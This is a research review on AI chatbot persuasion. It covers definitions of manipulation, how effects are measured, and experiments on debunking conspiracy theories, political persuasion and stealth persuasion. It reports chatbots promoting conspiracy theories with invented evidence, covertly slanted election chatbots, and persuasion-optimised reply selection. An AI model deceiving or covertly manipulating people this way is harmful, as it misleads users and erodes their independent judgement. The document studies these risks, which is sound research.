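# Should AI Chatbots Be Allowed to Persuade People About Politics and Facts?

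## What persuasion is, when it becomes manipulation, and how it is measured

AI chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which learn to predict text by training on vast amounts of writing. Developers then train the models further to act as assistants. People use chatbots to look things up, draft letters and talk through problems, and those conversations can change what people believe. Researchers have been measuring the size of these changes for several years. Philosophers, developers and legislators disagree about whether companies should allow chatbots to change people's beliefs, and on which subjects.

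Two cases support opposite sides of that dispute. In the first, a man who believes his government staged a terrorist attack agrees to discuss it with a chatbot. The chatbot answers his evidence point by point, and he ends the conversation less sure of the theory, as many participants did when psychologists ran this as an experiment. In the second, a woman asks a chatbot to explain two candidates' tax plans. The chatbot's company has instructed it to favour one candidate, and she ends up leaning towards that candidate without learning about the instruction. Election experiments suggest that chatbots can shift voters' preferences too.

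The cases differ in two ways. The man agreed to be argued with, and the woman did not. His theory is also false, whereas evidence alone cannot settle which candidate she should prefer. Anyone who approves of his conversation but objects to hers has to decide which difference matters, because a campaign chatbot that disclosed its purpose would remove only the first.

### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

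Persuasion here means changing what someone believes, prefers or does through communication, whether by good arguments or dirty tricks. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, uses the word in much the same way. It distinguishes persuasion from coercion, which works through incentives nobody could reasonably resist, and from exploitation, which takes unfair advantage of a person's circumstances.

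Rational persuasion changes minds with reasons that the listener can inspect and reject. El-Sayed and colleagues define a chatbot's output as rationally persuasive if it is likely to convince people with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. They define it as manipulative if it is likely to convince people by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. Deception is narrower because it means causing false beliefs. A charity that plays on a donor's guilt may manipulate the donor without causing a false belief.

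Most accounts of deception require an intention to deceive, which is hard to apply to chatbots. A language model may invent a slander about a real person without anyone at the company intending it. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, therefore defines AI deception by its effects. A statement is deceptive if it leads people away from what they would believe under "semi-ideal" conditions, with all the relevant information and enough time to think. It is manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would make under those conditions.

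The method of persuasion is separate from its outcome. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is persuaded, with good reasons, to feed a child a nutritious meal that contains something the child is allergic to. A trick can also leave its victim better off, so showing that a chatbot gave someone a truer belief does not show that its method was acceptable. Many real conversations also mix good reasons with manipulation, as when a fitness coach cites the medical evidence for exercise and then shames the client about their weight.

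### Three tests of manipulation

Philosophers mostly agree that manipulation differs from rational persuasion, but they disagree about what makes the difference.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weak points in how that person decides. Influence is covert if the target does not notice it and could not easily notice it. This fits the common intuition that people need to know a salesman is trying to influence them before they can discount what he says or walk away.

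Some manipulation happens in plain sight, though. The philosopher Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, takes an example from Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father tells her repeatedly that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. She can see what he is doing. Klenk has another objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden, and it does not depend on intuitions about Janice. If manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the target happens to spot it, so whether someone counts as a manipulator depends on the target's luck. Governments might then teach the public to recognise tricks when they could instead restrain the people who use them. For chatbots, it is also unclear whether the thing hidden must be the goal, the psychological mechanism or the fact that a machine wrote the text. On the last reading,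 every unlabelled piece of AI writing would be manipulative.

Under a rival test, influence is manipulative if it bypasses the target's reasoning. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition is similar, since it emphasizes biases and degraded decisions, although it also covers plain misrepresentation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains that "bypass" can be read too narrowly or too broadly. Taken literally, it covers little beyond hypnosis and the subliminal advertising of popular legend, and leaves out nagging and peer pressure, whose targets keep thinking throughout. If it covers any influence that is not strictly rational, then graphic warnings about smoking and dressing well for a job interview count as manipulation. Even believing what a reliable person tells us involves little conscious deliberation, though we don't call it manipulation.

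Under Klenk's own test, whether influence is manipulative depends on why the influencer chose it. A manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether the method shows the person any reasons for it. For example, a campaign might fill an advertisement with foreign-looking faces because those images stir up the most hostility. Its staff use whatever works, and may not intend to plant any false belief. Klenk first called this disregard "carelessness" but, as he explains in *Rethinking Manipulation*, changed the word to "indifference" because manipulators often plan with great care.

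The indifference test suits machines better than tests based on intention, because it can be applied to a system's function. If a developer rewards a model only for shifting opinions, then giving people good reasons is not part of the model's function, whatever one thinks about machine intentions. The main objection is that the test may be too broad. A language model has no evident concern for anyone's reasons, and Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, concedes that all generative AI might count as manipulative, in which case the word could not separate acceptable systems from unacceptable ones. He suggests comparing what a system produced with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. This is sensible, but someone would first have to specify the comparison text.

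### Three hard cases

The tests agree about crude fraud. They come apart over chatbots that tell no lies:

| Is it manipulation? | Hidden influence | Bypassed reasoning | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disclosed advocate that says only true but one-sided things | No | Probably not | Depends on why the operator chose those facts |
| An openly persuasive bot that gives more facts than anyone could check | No | Arguably yes | Yes, if the volume is there only because it works |
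| A hidden persuader that is fully accurate | Yes | No, on a narrow reading | Depends on how the operator chose the arguments |

The disclosed advocate resembles a barrister. Listeners know they are hearing one side and can look for the other, and the facts they hear are real reasons. An operator passes Klenk's test if it picks those facts because they make the best honest case, but fails if it picks whatever moved previous users without caring whether it bears on the question, even if the resulting text is identical. Tarsney would judge both operators more harshly. He describes a carmaker that advertises a safety award but omits a competitor's better one. People tolerate this from advertisers because they expect it and adjust for it, but he doubts that they can adjust as well to systems that produce such messages in enormous quantities and tailor them to each reader. On his account, the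 selection is deceptive if it leaves people further from what they would believe with the full picture, and labelling the system an "advocate" would not necessarily prevent that.

Each claim in the flood of facts appeals to reason, and the listener could in principle check any one of them, but nobody can check forty in ten minutes. At some point the listener stops weighing the claims and assumes that so much evidence must support the conclusion, which is the kind of mental shortcut El-Sayed and colleagues have in mind. A defender could reply that people rely on experts in the same way every day, but the strength of that reply depends on how accurate the facts are, which the listener cannot check.

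The accurate hidden persuader is the woman's chatbot from the opening, with any falsehoods removed. On Susser and colleagues' view, it is clearly manipulative, because she believes it is explaining when it is campaigning. Yet every statement she reads is true, and she can reason about each one. The chatbot is therefore manipulative under the bypassing test only if its silence about its purpose counts as misrepresentation. Counting it that way seems right to many people, but it makes manipulation depend on hiddenness again.

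The evidence an inspector would need also depends on the test. To look for hidden influence, the inspector would check what a company discloses to its users. Testing for bypassed reasoning would require psychological experiments, and testing for indifference would require the instructions and training records that only the developer holds. Legal definitions of manipulation draw on several of these ideas and have the same practical problem.

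### How researchers measure persuasion

None of these distinctions appears in the usual measure of persuasion, which registers how far people moved and not how they came to move.

Suppose that researchers ask 2,000 people how strongly they agree, from 0 to 100, that drivers should pay to enter the city centre. A random draw gives half of them a conversation with a chatbot that argues for the charge. The other half, the control group, chat with it about cooking. Average agreement starts at 40 in both groups. It ends at 52 in the persuaded group and 43 in the control group, where perhaps the question itself had set people thinking about traffic. The effect is the difference between the two changes:

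(52 − 40) − (43 − 40) = 9 percentage points

Without the control group, the researchers would have reported a shift of 12 points instead of 9. The 9 points are an average, so everyone may have moved by 9, or one person in five may have moved by 45 while the rest did not move. Those two results would mean very different things in a close election.

Percentages and percentage points are easy to confuse. If belief in a conspiracy theory stands at 80 out of 100, a 20% reduction lowers it by 16 points to 64, while a 20-point fall lowers it to 60. The difference is larger for people who start with weaker beliefs. At 30, a 20% reduction removes 6 points, while a 20-point fall removes two-thirds of the belief. Before comparing a debunking study that reports a percentage reduction with an election study that reports points, readers need to convert the results to the same scale.

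To combine studies that use different scales, statisticians divide the difference between two groups' average answers by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. The result, with a small correction for sample size, is called Hedges' *g*. If answers in the traffic example had a standard deviation of 30 points, the 9-point effect would give a *g* of about 0.3.

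What a study measures matters as much as how it calculates the effect. Some studies measure attitudes, some measure intentions, and a few measure behavior. Others only ask whether a message seems persuasive. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) point out in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* that this may overstate the message's real influence.

### Early research

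The first experiments mostly tested single written messages. One showed 4,116 people short pieces of propaganda, some written by GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, and measured how much they agreed with the claims. Another, with samples of 600 and 1,008, found that policy messages written by GPT-3 and its successor GPT-3.5 were at least as persuasive as those written by people. Health stories written by the later GPT-4 did not outperform human ones. In 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that each generation of Claude wrote more persuasive short arguments than the last, and that it found no statistically significant difference between its best model at the time and human writers.

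Hölbling and colleagues pooled experiments that directly compared AI and human persuaders. Only seven studies met their criteria, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons. The average difference was a *g* of 0.02 in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. On the scale of the traffic example, that is about half a point, which is negligible. But the difference would be near zero whether AI and humans were both very persuasive or neither had any effect, so it does not measure how much a chatbot changes minds.

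The average also combines results that disagree, and Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the variation between comparisons reflects real differences between the studies, not chance. When they analysed model, subject and format together, AI was clearly more persuasive relative to humans in conversations than in single messages. This result is uncertain because twelve comparisons are very few for such an analysis, as they acknowledge, and the analysis also ranks GPT-3 above the far more capable GPT-4. Only GPT-4 appears in both formats, and its conversations were about politics while its single messages were about health, so the effect of format is hard to separate from the effect of topic. Their search ended in May 2025, and the newest model included is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now several generations old.

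## Experiments on factual beliefs

Many psychologists have doubted that evidence can do much to change belief in conspiracy theories. A common explanation is that people believe the theories because they satisfy a need for control, certainty or uniqueness, so contrary facts make no difference. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, proposed a simpler explanation, that nobody had given believers good enough counterevidence. Believers often know more about their theory than the people who argue with them, and different believers have different reasons for holding it. A chatbot can respond to the reasons a particular person gives for doubting the Moon landings, while a leaflet cannot cover everyone's.

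### The 2024 experiments

The participants, all American adults, each described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models, summarized each theory in one sentence. Participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the researchers excluded anyone who rated it below 50.

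The researchers then randomly assigned about 60% of participants to discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo. The control group chatted with it about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. In the debunking group, the researchers gave the model each person's theory, reasons and confidence rating, and instructed it to persuade them out of the belief. It answered their evidence over three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average. Participants rated the sentence again straight afterwards, and those in the first of the two experiments also rated it 10 days and two months later.

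In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the debunking group than in the control group. In the second, it fell by 12.3 points more. The debunking group's belief fell by about 20% from its initial level in both experiments, but most people in the group remained believers. In the first experiment, 27% of them ended below the midpoint of the scale, meaning they thought the theory was more likely false than true, compared with 2% of the control group.

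Costello and colleagues found that the change lasted, with no significant rebound at either follow-up. Even if the roughly 14% of participants who did not come back had all reverted to their original beliefs, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

The effect also spread to theories the chatbot had not discussed. Average belief in 15 well-known conspiracy theories fell by 3 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.6 in the control group. In the second experiment, participants in the debunking group became more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted their theory. They were not clearly less willing to join a protest supporting it, but few had wanted to join one beforehand.

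The effect was weaker for people who considered the theory central to their worldview. Among those who gave it the highest importance rating, the drop was 5.8 points (95% confidence interval: 0.3 to 11.4).

A professional fact-checker assessed 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. That is a small sample from more than a thousand conversations, but it is evidence against the idea that the chatbot persuaded people by making things up. About 1% of participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief in it did not fall, although there were too few of them for a precise estimate.

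### The data problems

In June 2026 *Science* issued an expression of concern about the article it had published. Journals use these notices to warn readers about possible problems while they investigate. Phelan summarised the notice for the journal's publisher in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. Costello and his co-authors had learned that some published values were hard to reproduce from the public dataset. They investigated and found that the article and the analysis code applied the screening criteria inconsistently, and that an error in merging code had added extraneous rows to the dataset. They sent *Science* a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

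The corrected archive that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026 has 748 screened participants in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, for a total of 2,094. The original article reported 774 in the first experiment and 2,190 in total. The primary analyses use the 2,044 people in the corrected archive who rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The average reduction in belief is still about 20%.

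*Science* does not appear to have published a correction as of early December 2026. The detailed figures above come from the original article, so they are provisional until a correction is published.

There is some independent replication, which is more reassuring than a reanalysis by the original team. In *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. The article includes no sample sizes or effect sizes for them. Most of the larger follow-up experiments come from the original researchers and their collaborators.

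### Why it works, and on which beliefs

A chatbot might change minds because it is patient or polite, or because people think machines are neutral. *Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) tested possible explanations by varying the conversation in eight ways with 1,297 participants. The effect persisted when the researchers told participants that the AI aimed to change their minds, when they asked participants to debate it, when the AI kept its answers concise, and when it offered factual information without otherwise trying to persuade. The effect disappeared only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without presenting any counterevidence.

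Whether people think they are talking to an AI or a human seems to matter less. In an experiment with 955 people, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025, *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*) found that conversations with an AI still reduced conspiracy beliefs when participants took it for a human.

These results suggest that debunking of this kind is largely rational persuasion. It doesn't depend on hiding the goal, and it fails without reasons.

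Antisemitic conspiracy theories are a harder test, because prejudice may sustain them whatever the evidence. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one such theory. Some discussed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tried to debunk it. Others discussed working from home, and a third group only read a warning that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. The debunking conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with the unrelated chat and by 9.3 compared with the warning. The comparison with the warning helps rule out the possibility that participants only wanted to please the researchers, since the warning would have given them the same motive.

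Participants' reasons also varied widely, which helps explain why tailored answers might succeed where a standard rebuttal fails. Of the claims people made in support of the "Great Replacement", the theory that Jews are orchestrating the replacement of white Christians, 60% were each made by only one participant.

The effect was weaker among the quarter of participants who most strongly believed antisemitic theories in general. Average favourability towards Jews did not change, although it rose by 7.3 points among the 266 participants who were initially unfavourable. Rabb and colleagues estimated that 49% of the original effect on belief remained about a month later. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, supported the study.

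In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. The strongest election deniers changed their minds most. Tailoring the argument to participants' values worked no better than tailoring the information.

The method may also help counter conspiracy theories that are still emerging. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, when reliable facts were still scarce. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, reports that researchers have shown that chatbots can do this.

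### The same method in reverse

If people change their minds because a chatbot gives them facts, it matters whether they can tell real facts from invented ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,996 Americans. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a separate check rated about nine in ten of these theories false. The researchers randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against the theory, and in three of the experiments they allowed it to invent evidence.

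The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed nearly all safeguards. The second used the standard model, which argued for conspiracy theories just as readily. The third added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments, and the fourth compared leading models from four developers. The table shows how far average belief moved on the 0 to 100 scale and how many of the claims the chatbot made in support of the theory were false.

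| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

Truth had no consistent advantage except when the model was instructed to be accurate. In the first experiment, participants rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracies as a better conversation partner than the one that debunked them. They found its arguments stronger and its information newer, and their trust in AI rose more. Their approval did not show that it had informed them well. GPT-4o made about 13 concrete, checkable claims in a typical conversation of five or six minutes, too many to verify. Participants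 in both groups were weighing what looked like evidence, so a person can reason throughout a conversation and still end up worse informed.

The accuracy instruction cut the promotional effect by roughly two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. Part of the reduction came from GPT-4o making no real attempt to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was told to. It often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out accurate facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. But the instruction also reduced the chatbot's effect when it did argue for the theory, to 64% of the standard model's. Experiments on political persuasion have found a harsher trade-off between accuracy and persuasiveness.

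The remaining effect suggests that accuracy rules may not be enough. A chatbot can mislead by choosing which true facts to present, as Tarsney warned, and fact-checking each sentence will not catch that.

In the fourth experiment, researchers told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to promote a conspiracy theory, but it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 16%. Average belief fell by 14 points. The researchers had not instructed it to be accurate, so a developer can evidently build this resistance into a model. The other three developers' models, with their default safeguards on, mostly complied.

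Correction worked well. After the experiment, participants the chatbot had tried to convince learned that it might have used false information, and then talked to a second chatbot that rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. Conditions were close to ideal, since the correction came immediately and began by discrediting the source. People misled by a chatbot at home may never find out. The researchers could not ethically leave participants misled, so they could not measure how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

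Costello and colleagues also found two asymmetries in favour of truth. First, debunking produced more very large changes of mind. In the first experiment, 16% of debunked participants moved by at least 40 points in the chatbot's direction, compared with 7% of those it tried to convince. Second, debunking had a larger effect on what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. After conversations with the models that promoted the theory, the share who would post in favour rose by less than 10 points, and the rise was not statistically significant for any of the models.

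People may be more careful about what they share publicly than about what they privately believe. If that holds on real platforms, false beliefs that chatbots create would spread less easily than the corrections, but nobody in the experiment posted anything.

### Who would talk to a debunking chatbot?

The participants in all these experiments had agreed to take part in a study, usually for pay, and the researchers chose the chatbot for them. Outside a study, someone who distrusts official accounts has to choose to talk to such a chatbot, and Costello and colleagues thought it unlikely that many entrenched believers would.

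Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, examined data from the public website debunkbot.com, which had drawn more than 30,000 visitors in about four months. The great majority left without finishing a conversation. Among the respondents, 68% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, 11.5% were Republicans or leaned Republican, and more had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma. About 61% reported less confidence in their theory afterwards, while 17% reported more. These percentages are weak evidence of the bot's effect, because there was no control group and an unknown number of people were not using the bot seriously. The data do suggest that a debunking website mostly attracts people who are curious about debunking.

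One way around this is to post corrections where people already are. In a *Wall Street Journal* interview that To Vima republished, Rand described bots on the social network Bluesky that fact-check a post when someone tags them, so other readers also see the answer. He was less sure about ordinary commercial chatbots, which might correct a user's conspiracy theory or flatter the user instead.

Averages can also hide people who react badly. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) read the transcripts of the 2024 conversations and found that resistance was central among the participants most invested in their theories. Some thought the chatbot naive for trusting official sources, and one told it, "I can't argue with a computer." Wardle and colleagues suspect that such conversations may harden some people's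 beliefs or put them off chatbots. The transcripts cannot establish this, because they do not show what those people would have believed without the conversation. A follow-up study of the people who resisted would be worthwhile.

The durability results have a similar gap, because the researchers in the 2024 study did not track what participants read or watched during the two months after the conversation. Some presumably went back to the forums and channels where they had picked up the theory. The lasting average effect could come mainly from people who rarely encountered the theory again, while those who heard it every day returned to believing it. If so, one eight-minute conversation would have little lasting effect on someone who returns to such a source each evening. A fair test would have to follow both participants' beliefs and their sources for much longer.

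## Experiments on political views, and what happens in ordinary use

Most conspiracy theories are false, so a chatbot that argues against one has most of the evidence on its side. But on a political question such as whether to raise the minimum wage, there are facts to cite for and against, and people who accept all of them may still disagree about the policy. An operator can set a chatbot to argue either way. Two large studies published on the same day in December 2025 found that such chatbots can move opinions in either direction, at least among people who have agreed to talk to them.

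### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The first study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, drew on 76,977 responses from British adults. Nineteen language models argued for stances on 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, or about nine minutes. Reading a 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved their ratings 6.1 points, and talking to it moved them 2.9 points more than the message did. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

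The main purpose was to find out which changes to a chatbot make it more persuasive:

| Change | Added effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Choosing the reply that a second model predicts will persuade best (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
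| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| Personalization | 0.4 |

The first row reflects a difference in post-training, since the two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size. OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed. The second row shows the effect of a method the researchers built. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each possible reply would shift the other person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to shift it most. With this method, an open model small enough to run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Safeguards on the largest commercial models would therefore not stop a campaign with modest resources and some technical skill.

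The researchers' headline figures are larger because they are relative increases. Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting raised it by up to 27%. The 27% is a rise from 8.3 points, when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible, to 10.6 points, when it was told to use facts.

Model size mattered less than many people had feared. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, an earlier study by Hackenburg and other colleagues, had found that larger models wrote only slightly more persuasive messages. The benefit of size was clearer in conversation, but differences in post-training could outweigh it. The March 2025 GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, although researchers believe those models are considerably larger. All these models are now old, so the ranking of methods is more useful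 than the absolute numbers.

The small effect of personalization adds to mixed evidence from other studies. Matz and colleagues reported in 2024 that messages ChatGPT matched to people's psychological profiles were more influential than unmatched ones. Salvi and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had basic personal information about the person it was debating, but not clearly so without it. Hackenburg and Margetts, however, found in 2024 that political messages GPT-4 tailored to individuals were no more persuasive than its best generic message.

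Some of this disagreement comes from what the researchers compared. Matz and colleagues relied largely on people's ratings of the messages, which can overstate influence, and a win over human opponents does not show how much the personal information helped. The 2025 study compared personalized and unpersonalized chatbots directly and on a far larger scale. It estimated that personalization added 0.4 points (95% confidence interval: 0.2 to 0.6), which suggests that it helps, but not much. The personalization used only participants' initial views and their reasons, plus nine demographic and political details in the more advanced versions. A company that holds years of someone's private conversations would have much more information to use, and nobody has tested that at this scale.

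### More claims, less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. The plain instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best and produced the highest claim density. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all experimental conditions.

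Accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims per conversation rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. A separate AI fact-checker rated 62% of its claims accurate when it was told to use facts, down from 78% under other instructions. Professional fact-checkers rated a sample of the claims, and their ratings agreed closely with the AI's.

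The evidence suggests that falsehoods are not what persuade people. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of false claims also did not predict persuasion once they took the total number of claims into account. It is more likely that a model that must produce many supporting facts runs out of solid ones and adds doubtful ones, which listeners accept just as readily.

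If so, developers may be able to separate persuasiveness from inaccuracy. In one test, training models to imitate successful conversations improved their accuracy by 4.9 points without making them less persuasive. In the conspiracy experiments, debunking remained about as effective with the accuracy instruction as without it. But a developer or campaign that optimizes only for persuasion has no reason to do this. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining all the most effective methods would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they initially disagreed, while making claims of which about 30% would be inaccurate.

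### Candidates in real elections

The other December 2025 study, by Lin, Rand, Pennycook and colleagues, tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of candidates, which are usually firmer than their views of policies. More than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters a little over two points towards Trump.

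The effects were larger in the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, at around ten points among voters who had opposed the chatbot's candidate, and reached double digits in an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure. American voters had heard about Trump and Harris for years, which may have left less room for new information to change their minds. Vargiu and Nai note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, that about a third of the effect remained a month later and that chatbots did better when discussing policy than personality. The psychology news site PsyPost reports that persuasion fell by more than half when the researchers prevented chatbots from using facts and evidence.

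In all three countries, chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-wing candidates, although the researchers had not asked for this difference. The models may have learned it from the political writing in their training data, but the experiments could not establish the cause. A company that gave both sides the same chatbot and the same instructions might still give voters less reliable information about one candidate than the other.

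The 3.9-point shift is about four times the average effect of the political advertisements that researchers tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. But the comparison needs care, because a six-minute conversation takes much more attention than a typical advertisement, and the participants had agreed to give it. A campaign can also show an advertisement to millions of people who never asked to see it. A four-point shift doesn't mean that four voters in a hundred changed sides, because someone who moves from 5 to 9 out of 100 on a preference scale will almost certainly still vote for the same candidate.

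### Chatbots against expert humans

Neither study shows whether a skilled person could have done as well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, to argue about British policy issues in text chats. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

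Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, though the increase was not statistically significant, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

The researchers then limited the AI to the debaters' speed and message length. It had been sending 294-word replies in less than a second, while debaters had typed about 54 words in a minute and a half. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached group was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval: −1.7 to 1.6), and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

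This is strong evidence that the AI's advantage came from how much it wrote, rather than from better rhetoric or a deeper understanding of people. It is weaker evidence that the number of claims mattered, because the restriction changed speed, length and claim density together. The format also favoured the AI, since champion debaters can speak much faster than they can type. The experiment did not test how a chatbot would compare with them face to face.

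Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why a large number of claims might persuade. Each claim may add a little weight to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. People may also treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Only the first two would be rational persuasion, and only if the claims were true. The experiments cannot show which of these explanations hold. They do show that participants were poor judges of accuracy, since those who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

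When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. By contrast, belief in conspiracy theories had not rebounded significantly after two months. The follow-up periods differ too much for a direct comparison, but changes in political opinion may fade faster because people keep hearing the other side.

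Chatbots can also affect what people do. In another of the team's experiments, participants who talked to an AI gave Save the Children 14.7 percentage points more of a £1 bonus than those who talked to professional fundraisers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots raised the share of participants who signed a real petition by 12.8 points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Effects on attitudes were not correlated with effects on actions, so a chatbot that is better at changing people's minds may not be better at getting them to sign.

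### When people choose their own conversations

Every experiment so far supplied people willing to have the conversation, whom a campaign or company would have to find for itself. A survey experiment measures persuasiveness, which is how much a conversation changes the views of someone who has it. Its design fixes exposure, which is how many people have the conversation, how often and for how long.

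Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 participants among three groups for an eight-week field experiment. One group had a custom-built chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, so the amount of exposure varied. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot, and one of them afterward had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

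Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. These effects were equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

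The explanation is plausible, since people mostly use chatbots for other things and may go weeks without mentioning a given policy. But the average effect doesn't show whether stealth persuasion is powerful or weak when the policy does come up. Suppose that one participant in ten brought up the policy, and that the chatbot moved each of them by 0.36 standard deviations. The average across the whole group would be 0.036, close to what Kalla found. The average could be the same if everyone had brought up the policy and the chatbot had barely moved any of them.

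The distinction matters for subjects that people do ask about. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) cites a September 2026 survey in which 11% of registered American voters said they used chatbots for election information. A voter who asks a chatbot to compare two candidates exposes herself to any slant in its answer, like the woman with the tax question at the start of this report. Kalla's experiment covered one economic policy, so it cannot show how a hidden slant would affect her, or people asking about a local measure they had never heard of. Kalla's chatbot also waited for its subject to come up, but another system could steer conversations towards politics, or slant its answers on dozens of subjects at once.

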